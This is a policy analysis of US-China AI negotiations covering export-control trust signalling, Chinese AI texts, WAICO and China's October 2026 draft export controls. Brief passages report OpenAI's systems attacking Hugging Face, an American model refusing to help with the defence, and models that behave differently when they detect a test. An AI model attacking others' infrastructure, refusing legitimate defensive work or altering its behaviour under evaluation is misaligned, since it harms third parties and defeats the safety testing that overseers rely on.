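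A president's promise may not hold even until the end of his term. Bessent and Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the controls, sat beside Trump as he spoke. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never before seen a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that the bureau hadn't written itself. If other departments can write controls during a friendly president's term, Beijing has reason to want a promise that binds the whole government.

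American law makes it difficult for a president to make a lasting promise of restraint. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a lesser agreement alone, but the next president can drop it, as Trump dropped the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran that China had helped to negotiate. Congress could also order new controls despite a president's promise, and the House has already passed a bill on Chinese access to cloud computing.

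Beijing has responded by making mostly short-term commitments. After Busan, it matched the American suspensions for one year, and then for two more months. This suggests that it wants each of its concessions to last only as long as the one it receives in return, though it may simply want to keep the threat of rare earth controls available.

Beijing's rationing of Nvidia's H200 chips suggests that Chinese officials value a supply nobody can cut off more than permission to buy, unless they were only holding out for newer models.

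Together, the evidence supports these conditions:

- **Relief from export controls, or at least a freeze.** Officials state this demand openly. Cui Fan's proposal for a standstill during negotiations is a scholar's version of it.
- **Limits on American laboratories as well as Chinese ones.** Commentators and scholars press this point more than officials do.
- **Terms that survive a new president or Congress.** This is mainly an inference from Beijing's conduct and from Chinese complaints about divided government in Washington.
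- **Equal status in writing the rules.** Officials state this too, most recently through *duideng*.
- **A way to check compliance.** Scholars propose modest versions, such as agreed rules on reporting incidents.

The last condition helps explain why the first matters so much in a debate about AI safety. Beijing can confirm that Washington has suspended an export control by reading the Federal Register and counting deliveries. It has no comparable way to confirm that an American laboratory has slowed down, because the laboratory trains its models in its own data centres.

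### How an American act could change Beijing's mind

Kydd treats trust as the probability that the other state would rather return cooperation than exploit it. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose Beijing sees a 0.30 chance that American aims are limited, meaning that Washington wants protection from particular dangers and would otherwise leave China's development alone.

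| What Washington does | Probability if its aims are limited | Probability if they are not | Beijing's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that it does not seek to contain China | The same | The same | 0.30 |
| Suspends a control that it values | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Then issues a new control before a summit | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.36 |

These figures can be worked out using 100 hypothetical American governments, 30 with limited aims and 70 without. All 100 would deny containment, so Beijing learns nothing from the denial. Eighteen of the 30 would suspend the control, and so would 14 of the 70. A suspension therefore raises the probability that Beijing faces a government with limited aims from 0.30 to 18 out of 32, or 0.56. A new control before a summit then undoes most of that increase.

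Whether 0.56 is enough depends on how much Beijing would lose if Washington cheated, compared with what it would gain if Washington kept its word. If the loss and the gain are equal, Beijing should cooperate when its belief is above 0.50, so one suspension would be enough. If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold rises to 0.75. An agreement to slow down AI may well be closer to the second case, because if Washington cheated, it could build a lead that China might never close.

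A second suspension of equal weight, with no new control in between, would raise the belief to 0.79 and make even the dangerous agreement worth accepting. With the new control in between, the belief would reach only 0.62. A new control therefore reduces Washington's credibility as well as prompting Chinese countermeasures.

These figures assume Washington acts freely. If it were under pressure from a rare earth shortage, the probabilities from the Busan truce example (0.9 and 0.8) would apply, and the suspension would raise Beijing's belief only from 0.30 to 0.33.

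### Why small steps help, and when they are too small

Beijing needs less trust to accept an agreement that puts less at risk. If the possible loss is only a third of the possible gain, the threshold falls to 0.25, and Beijing can cooperate at its starting belief of 0.30. Steps that either side can reverse also reduce the risk, because a government that discovers cheating can stop before it loses much more. If a step goes well, both governments will know more about each other when they next negotiate.

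Kydd's model also explains why a first step can be too small. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets it out as a two-round game. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. For a benign player, mutual cooperation is worth 2 points and cheating a cooperative partner is worth 1. For a hostile player, mutual cooperation is worth 1 and cheating is worth 2. Either type loses 1 point if it cooperates and the other cheats, and gets nothing if neither cooperates.

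A hostile player might cooperate in the first round so that it can cheat in the second. If the first round matters little, the player gives up almost nothing by cooperating, so its cooperation doesn't show that it is benign. If the first round matters too much, even a benign player is afraid to cooperate. With these payoffs and trust of 0.30 on both sides, benign players cooperate and hostile ones don't when the first round is worth between 0.6 and 1.5 times as much as the second. If trust falls to 0.10, the range shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.25. Deep distrust therefore requires a smaller first step and leaves much less room for error in choosing its size.

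People do worse than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes tested it with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, who played the game for money. As the first round became more valuable, a cooperative move became better evidence that a player was benign. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. But when players had only a one in three chance of facing a benign partner, pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even with first-round stakes that should have helped. Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for national leaders, who have advisers, long memories and much more to lose. The result still suggests that a well-chosen concession may fail to persuade.

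A useful first step for Washington, then, would pose little risk to China but require a hostile American government to give up something it values. The AI incident channel poses little risk to China, but a hostile government would give up little by agreeing to it. A one-year freeze on new chip controls might meet both conditions. A government determined to contain China would lose a year of tightening while Chinese companies found new ways around the rules, whereas one worried only about particular military uses would lose less. American officials would object that the loopholes would stay open during the freeze. That is a real drawback, but without it Beijing could learn nothing about American intentions from the freeze.

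Beijing could also learn from a US law that slowed American laboratories. The law would hold back American AI development whatever China did, so Beijing would not have to risk anything to learn from it.

### Four cases

None of the main American acts and proposals since 2024 meets all five conditions.

| Condition | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Busan suspensions | H200 sales | Amodei's proposals |
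|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief or a freeze | None | One new rule suspended; older chip controls stay | Partial, with caps and licences | None; he wants tighter controls |
| Limits on American laboratories | None, though it covers both governments | None | None | Yes, if Congress acts |
| Survives a change of leaders | So far, but not legally binding | Expires in January 2027 unless renewed | Officials can refuse each licence | A law could survive; a company's promise might not |
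| Equal status | Strong: nearly identical texts | Fairly strong: matched suspensions | Weak: Washington set the terms | Weak: democracies agree on standards first |
| Compliance is checkable | No | Yes, in published rules | Mostly, through licences and deliveries | Partly, through evaluators inside companies |

The Lima statement succeeded without relief from US restrictions or any means of verification, but it is a poor guide to an agreement on AI development, where cheating would bring greater gains. The Busan suspensions appear to be the strongest precedent, but they provide little evidence of American aims because Washington agreed to them under pressure.

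The H200 sales were less obviously a response to pressure, so they should be better evidence of US intentions. But even a hostile government could have wanted to earn the revenue and hurt Huawei.

Of these cases, only Amodei's proposals would restrain American AI development itself. They largely fail to meet the conditions that Chinese officials state most plainly, which are relief and equal status. The embedded evaluators would not help Beijing much unless it had reason to believe their reports. A version that kept the domestic limits and froze controls instead of tightening them would satisfy more of the Chinese conditions, but Amodei thinks the controls are what make a slowdown safe.

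### Whether to link chip controls to AI talks

Americans were debating this before the May summit, as the news site Domino Theory reported that month. McGuire, the former Biden official, wanted to pair narrow safety talks with controls that would "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible". That lead would let Washington write the regulations it thought best and then push China to adopt them. The strategy is coherent, but it conflicts directly with Beijing's demand for equal status.

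Anthropic based its argument on safety. It said that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release their products sooner and test them less, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Bessent likewise said that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were far ahead, but he did not say how much export controls contributed to the American lead.

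The company is probably right that caution is harder in a close race. But its argument also depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" gives Beijing some reason to expect Washington to use the lead to get further ahead.

Other Americans thought tighter controls would damage the talks. Triolo, the consultant, complained that Anthropic had not explained how safety cooperation could survive "sharper competitive denial". Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. He called the controls "an act of aggression" and said they had not stopped China from building powerful AI.

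The Trump administration has mostly kept chip controls and AI safety apart. When American negotiators proposed the incident notification mechanism in New York on 20 September, Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, said that chip controls were not on the agenda. The administration has bargained over chips elsewhere, as it did over the H20, so Beijing knows that the controls are negotiable, but safety has not yet been part of the exchange.

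### China's self-reliance and the value of concessions

A common American objection is that relaxing export controls would gain the United States nothing, because China wants to replace American technology anyway. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank that supports strict controls, points out that China created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and wrote chip self-sufficiency into its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, the following year. Both steps came before American chip controls, which the paper dates from after 2019. It concludes that Beijing "will pocket any export control relaxation" and continue pursuing self-sufficiency.

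The dates are right, so the controls did not create the policy, but they may still have changed it. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that the controls had prompted an "accelerated, whole-of-nation effort" to build a nearly complete domestic supply chain.

*The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Charles Sun, 2026) describes a cycle that US export controls could create. Controls make foreign chips scarce, so Chinese companies depend more on computing power that the state subsidises. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 percent if it does not, so choosing Chinese chips saves an extra 1 million yuan on a bill of 10 million. Companies then have more reason to follow the government's priorities and to acquire AI capability by any available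 means, including distilling American models. When they do, Washington calls for tighter controls and the cycle repeats. Sun accepts that the cycle would break down if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models.

Beijing's rationing of the H200 supports the FDD's prediction that Chinese officials would not let companies come to depend on American chips again. This makes chip sales a weaker signal of American intentions, because even a hostile government can offer chips at little risk if it expects Beijing to turn most of them away. Easing controls on chipmaking machines would be a far more informative signal because China needs the machines to become self-reliant, but that also makes it much harder for a benign American government to grant. A freeze lies between the two, and would not require China to give up self-reliance, a policy it began before the controls and will almost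 certainly continue.

### Whether Beijing's demands would grow

If McGuire is right that Beijing uses safety talks to seek American technology, each concession would lead to a new demand. Some evidence supports this. Researchers at Fudan University had already dismissed conditional chip licences as inadequate, and Wang Yi's 2021 demand covered almost every kind of restriction.

Any negotiator may ask for more after winning a concession, so Washington could protect itself by making each of its steps conditional on a Chinese one. It could offer a six-month freeze, name what it wants in return and let the freeze lapse if Beijing does not deliver. That would conflict with Cui's idea of a ratchet, under which neither side could undo what it had granted. A ratchet appeals more to the side that expects to receive the concessions, so Washington would probably accept a freeze long before it accepted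 a ratchet.

Beijing's behaviour after the remote-access rule is modest evidence against the fear of endless demands. Beijing threatened countermeasures, then extended its own mineral suspensions without getting the rule withdrawn.

### Whether relief would give up the lead that makes restraint safe

The hardest objection to answer is that if Washington lifted its chip controls in return for a promise it could not verify, China might catch up and then break the promise. In November 2026 Tencent said its next AI model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, attributes such delays to the American controls in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

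Mallaby's answer, that China has built powerful AI despite the controls, is true but incomplete. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmarks by 15 percent early in the year and by about 3 percent in October. But benchmarks measure models that companies have already trained, while a shortage of chips affects the next models and the number of customers a company can serve. The controls may therefore be constraining Chinese companies even as the benchmark gap closes.

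Washington can reasonably refuse to give up its most important controls for an unverifiable promise. Beijing can also reasonably refuse to slow down while those controls stay, because an American lead would make misplaced trust in Washington especially damaging. Each government's precautions increase the other's risk, and of the conditions listed, only better verification would reduce the risk to both.

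### Safety talks without chips

Several specialists would set this problem aside for now and discuss safety separately. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) rejects any deal that trades chips for safety commitments and calls a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. Sun Chenghao had also advised against a grand deal, so the preference is not only American.

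Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that the two sides start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. They could compare how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. He advises against revealing the specialised biological knowledge they feed into models, or how they try to make models disclose sensitive data. He thinks the timing is better than it was in Geneva because Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder found its results similar to his company's.

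At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, argued that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side. One possible subject is models that behave differently when they detect a test, which makes every developer's safety tests less reliable. Chan proposed "selective sharing", starting with incidents that are already public and adding more sensitive information later.

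James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable model yet. The two governments perceive the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations require, so he preferred standards and guidelines.

These talks could proceed at Beijing's present level of trust, because neither side would lose much if the other proved insincere. By Kydd's reasoning, they would reveal little about American aims for the same reason. They might still help with restraint if Chinese and American engineers developed tests that both governments accepted. A later agreement could then require a laboratory to pass those tests before it trained or released a more powerful model, which would give Beijing something to check besides an American president's word.

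## What China has offered in return

China has also given the United States assurances, and American officials cannot take them at face value either. They can judge each promise by what Beijing would lose by keeping it, which in most cases is very little.

### Promises about China's ambitions

Chinese leaders have said for half a century that China will never seek hegemony. Deng Xiaoping told the UN General Assembly in April 1974 that if China ever became a superpower that bullied and exploited others, the people of the world should oppose it and help the Chinese people overthrow it. Xi was more specific at Woodside in November 2023, when, according to the Chinese readout, he said that China had no plan to surpass or unseat the United States and that Washington should not scheme to suppress and contain China.

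The older promise would be a major concession if it ruled out China becoming the world's most powerful country, but Chinese officials do not interpret it that way. They use hegemony (霸权, *baquan*) to mean dominating and coercing others, so China could overtake the United States in every field and still claim to have kept its word. Xi's promise is harder to reconcile with the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A Chinese official could answer that leading in one technology does not unseat anyone. American officials defend the chip controls with a similar argument, that restricting one technology does not contain a country.

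Chinese diplomats also point out that China has not fought a major war since 1979 and has far fewer foreign bases than the United States. This record is better evidence than the promises, but China was too weak to do much else for most of that time, so it reveals little about how a stronger China would behave.

### The AI texts, clause by clause

China has also published several texts on AI, none of them legally binding. It submitted its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to a UN weapons conference. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and the World AI Conference in Shanghai adopted the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025.

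| Clause | What it would limit in China | What it asks of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2021: do not seek absolute military advantage through AI | Military AI, though "absolute" has no definition | To give up a commanding lead in military AI |
| 2021: never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony | How China uses AI weapons, but not whether it builds them | The same |
| 2021: restrain military AI research and keep weapons under human control | Weapons research, by a standard that each country sets for itself | The same |
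| 2023: do not use AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs | Covert influence campaigns | The same |
| 2023: keep AI under human control and test it according to its risk | Chinese developers, through domestic rules | Similar rules at home |
| 2023: no exclusive groups, technological monopolies or coercive measures that obstruct others' AI | Almost nothing at the time | To end the chip controls |
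| 2025: assess risks, share information about threats, promote open source | Nothing specific | To cooperate and lower barriers |

The clause on absolute advantage, which China Justice Observer puts first in its summary of the paper, comes closest to a limit on AI capability. But it would constrain the leading country more than the one behind, and in 2021 the United States was ahead. If China took the lead, the clause would become a real restraint on Beijing, and repeating it would be a much stronger signal. The Chinese Foreign Ministry was still citing the 2021 paper in April 2025.

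Critics noticed how much the paper leaves open. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) makes this criticism. In 2018, China had backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that a weapon would count only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so they would lose very little by giving it up.

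The 2023 clause against monopolies and coercive measures would require the most change from Washington and, when Xi announced it, required almost none from Beijing. Xi (2026) made a similar request in his July 2026 keynote at the World AI Conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. He called on countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, the usual Chinese complaint about American controls. In the same passage, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control.

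Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, called this Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) as a risk specific to AI. She doubted that he meant what foreign safety researchers mean by it, since Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control and a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thought that Chinese leaders took the danger more seriously now that Chinese models were near the frontier. If she is right, American officials have a more willing partner for safety talks than they had in Geneva in 2024, but China has still not promised restraint.

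### The Shanghai organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them. Seven more, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). No major Western democracy was among the founders.

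WAICO is meant to promote cooperation and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry mentions no limit on any member's AI. Alongside WAICO, China has offered aid. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

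The aid will cost Beijing money, but it would be a good investment even for a government that wanted to displace the United States. Writing in the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described WAICO as a bid to compete with Washington over AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, wrote that policymakers in Washington "are not the target audience" for the conference's appeals to diversity.

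Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society interprets WAICO more favourably. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he notes that its programme closely resembles a fund for AI skills and computing power that the UN secretary-general had proposed. He thinks China's motives are competitive but the work itself is useful, and recommends that Western governments seek observer status. That would also let them see whether WAICO's technical standards favour Chinese suppliers.

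### Open models

Chinese companies have given away some of the world's best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download, modify and run. This is more substantial than any of the diplomatic texts, because a company that publishes a model gives up control over who uses it and cannot take it back. A foreign customer who has downloaded Kimi K3 is therefore safe from the kind of sudden cut-off that ZTE suffered.

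Chinese leaders present open-source AI as a gift to the world. Li told the 2025 conference that China was willing to work with other countries on open source, according to China Daily. But open source is also domestic industrial policy. A 2025 cabinet plan for spreading AI through the economy includes building an open-source ecosystem among its aims, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes. Chinese laboratory leaders told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their models, and he concluded that commercial motives mattered more than political ones. A growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad, and free models attract customers.

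Schaefer also saw a strategic motive, because cheap open models could make the rest of the world dependent on Chinese technology. Chinese suspicion of Nvidia's chip sales rests on the same reasoning. Open models would create a weaker dependence than chips, since a customer can keep running a downloaded model even if its developer stops publishing new ones.

Open release lets American officials test the models that Chinese companies publish, but not the ones they keep back. Testing a published model shows what its developers could do when they released it, which makes it harder for China to hide its progress. But open release works against Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from criminals, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. The same freedom can help defenders. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, says that after OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face,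 a site that hosts AI models, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 helped with the defence when an American model refused.

### Company promises and domestic rules

Some Chinese companies have made promises that go further than their government's. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, the developer Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments along with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The signatories agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic commitments to test their models for dangers and maintain safety teams.

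The Seoul promise would be expensive to keep, since it could oblige Zhipu to abandon a model while its competitors carried on. But each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can force it to stop. Graylin found in July 2026 that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules and mostly did not prioritize loss of control. Several people he met argued that American chip controls made this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power uses less of it for testing. That is plausible, but a laboratory with more chips might just as easily use them to train a bigger model.

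Domestic rules bind companies more firmly, because the state can punish companies that break them. The lawyer Sarah Zhao describes three sets that China added in July 2026, on AI ethics, AI agents and AI that imitates people. According to Graylin, regulators still care most about information security and keeping politically sensitive material out of AI-generated content. The rules show that Beijing will accept some burden on its AI industry to control it. But they were not an offer to Washington, and Beijing can loosen them whenever it likes.

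### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three weeks after the Washington summit, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The proposal would add these to a catalogue that China has revised several times since 2001. Companies may not export technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list and need a licence to export those on its restricted list. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers at once.

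The Chinese magazine 南风窗 sets out the thresholds. The core technology of a large AI model would need a licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 calculations.
2. It had at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
3. It ranked among the ten most capable in the world.

Running 10,000 chips that each sustained a thousand trillion calculations a second would reach the first threshold in about 116 days. A model trained on data that the state classes as "important" would also fall under the controls. Planning technology for agents would need a licence if, for example, it could break a job into at least 20 steps with 80 percent accuracy and complete 90 percent of them. The draft also restricts some chip designs.

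The exemptions are wide. The table combines the magazine's account with the commerce ministry's published answers to reporters.

| Case | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| AI technology for generating malicious code; models trained on "core" state data; high-performance agents built mainly for defence, government or critical infrastructure | Export ban |
| A restricted model installed on a foreign customer's computers | Licence |
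| The same model on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A company publishing restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Foreigners using the model through an app, a website or a programming interface | No control |
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | No control |

Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but the magazine expects that the controls will not apply to their published versions. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the threshold, and the controls would apply to it because Baidu has kept it closed.

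The commerce ministry said one purpose of the revision was safety, to ensure "that AI remains under human control", as quoted by Chan (2026) in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. It also said the revision was routine and targeted no country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

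The draft offers only limited restraint. A ban on exporting tools that write malicious code would help keep them from criminals, as Washington wants. But a company could still get an automatic licence to publish a powerful model, which a criminal could then download. More importantly, the draft controls where technology goes but does not limit its development. A Chinese laboratory could train a model with a hundred times the threshold amount of computing power without a licence if it kept the model in China or offered it through an app.

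Some Americans saw the draft as leverage. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and that Washington might retaliate. The timing is weak evidence that Beijing meant the draft as leverage, because Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The draft also gives Beijing much less power over American companies than its rare-earth controls do, because those companies can keep using published Chinese models. It gives Beijing more influence over friendly countries, since the ministry promised WAICO members easier terms for some technology.

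Other evidence also suggests that Beijing was copying Washington. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule used the same threshold of 10^26 calculations for its control on advanced models and also exempted published models. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) noted that China's October 2025 controls had already borrowed from American rules. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department had briefly barred foreigners from two Anthropic models because of the models' hacking capabilities. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) described the Chinese plans, then still under discussion, as mirroring that order.

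Chinese commentators also stressed the motive of keeping technology in Chinese hands. The magazine traces the draft partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing forbade the sale in April 2026. Under the draft, exports include selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use there or letting a foreigner take control of its owner. Cui Fan, the trade law professor, said the catalogue would keep Chinese technology from being "cherry-picked" by others, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

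The draft therefore serves mainly to protect know-how, using American methods, and to a lesser extent to prevent proliferation. It also weakens Beijing's argument, made since 2023, that other countries should not put barriers in the way of AI development, because Beijing now restricts civilian AI technology on national security grounds. Beijing's defenders can fairly reply that the Chinese exemptions are much broader than the American ones and that the draft does not single out a country.

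### No offer to limit China's own frontier AI

The Chinese government is not known to have publicly offered to limit its frontier AI development. No known speech by a Chinese leader or official Chinese text proposes capping computing power, pausing training or slowing down, even if the United States did the same. In July 2026 Xi compared AI to a fine horse and said he wanted it to gallop "with both speed and stability".

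A few statements come close to an offer of restraint. The 2021 paper's call for self-restraint in research concerns weapons, and the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Zhipu's promise in Seoul bound only the company. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese scientists including Andrew Yao, acting in a personal capacity, joined foreign colleagues in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Beijing may have discussed limits privately, but Washington has reported no such offer.

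This silence does not prove that Beijing would refuse. The country that is behind has less reason to propose a freeze, which would keep it behind, and the American government has made no offer for Beijing to answer. But the exchange is still lopsided, because Chinese commentators demand binding limits on American laboratories before they will believe in an American slowdown, while their own government has not offered to accept the same limits.

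The October draft contains much of what such an offer would need. If officials can identify models that took 10^26 calculations to train, they could require a safety test before a laboratory trained a model above some higher threshold, and promise to enforce the rule if Washington enforced an equivalent one. Keeping that promise would require China to give something up, unlike keeping a promise never to seek hegemony.

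### American doubts and Chinese replies

American officials would still have to verify that China was keeping such a promise, which secrecy would make difficult. China's most capable evaluator is probably Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Triolo, it also develops its own models and receives government support, and there is little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release. Several Chinese participants told Graylin that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation in the style of the UN's nuclear agency, but they also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. The Chinese government has not offered to admit inspectors, which would be harder than supporting a standard.

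A second American worry is that civilian AI serves the Chinese armed forces. Washington keeps a list of what it calls Chinese military companies, and when it added more in 2026, Beijing called the practice "egregious". According to MOFCOM (2026), the ministry put 10 American organisations on an export control list and took government procurement measures against 46 American companies. Chinese critics can point out that the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. That is a good argument against treating military work as proof of bad intent, but it does not address the practical worry that Chinese companies may pass computing power to the armed forces.

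Americans also cite promises that they think China broke. In Washington in September 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it later installed missiles. Beijing called these defensive facilities on its own territory and accused the US Navy of militarising the area. During the same visit, both governments promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. By 2018, American officials said that China was breaking this promise, but China denied it. In 2021, China backed UNESCO guidelines on AI that reject mass surveillance, but *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), published by the American research organisation CNA, did not expect China to end its own surveillance programme.

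Xi's statement on the Spratlys did not define "militarise", so each side could apply its own meaning, as both have done with "containment". The Lima statement creates the same problem for AI because it does not define "human control".

American accusations of model copying add another difficulty. Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones. Chinese officials have called such charges groundless, and a Global Times commentary that month attributed American alarm to the strength of Chinese models, according to Asia Times (2026). But the commerce ministry seems to consider distillation harmful. FDD, citing Reuters, writes that the ministry discussed tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. In any agreement on restraint, a limit on computing power alone would constrain a company that distils a stronger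 model less than the company it copied, because the copier needs less computing power to reach a given level.

Chinese contacts floated more modest trades at the Shanghai conference in July. Most often, they asked that Washington take companies such as Alibaba and Tencent off its lists. In return, they suggested joint investment in AI infrastructure for developing countries, and Beijing signalled that it might press Chinese exporters to compete less aggressively. They did not ask for Huawei's removal, because the company regards its listing as permanent.

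Graylin fairly presents the sceptics' case that Beijing would give up little by making any of these openings, while removing a company from a list could give it real capability. He would still try removing a few companies on conditions, because Washington could reverse the step and check what China did in exchange. His argument is persuasive for companies whose listing rests on weak evidence, but for a company with documented military customers, Washington would be giving up a real protection, and Beijing has so far offered nothing of similar value in AI.
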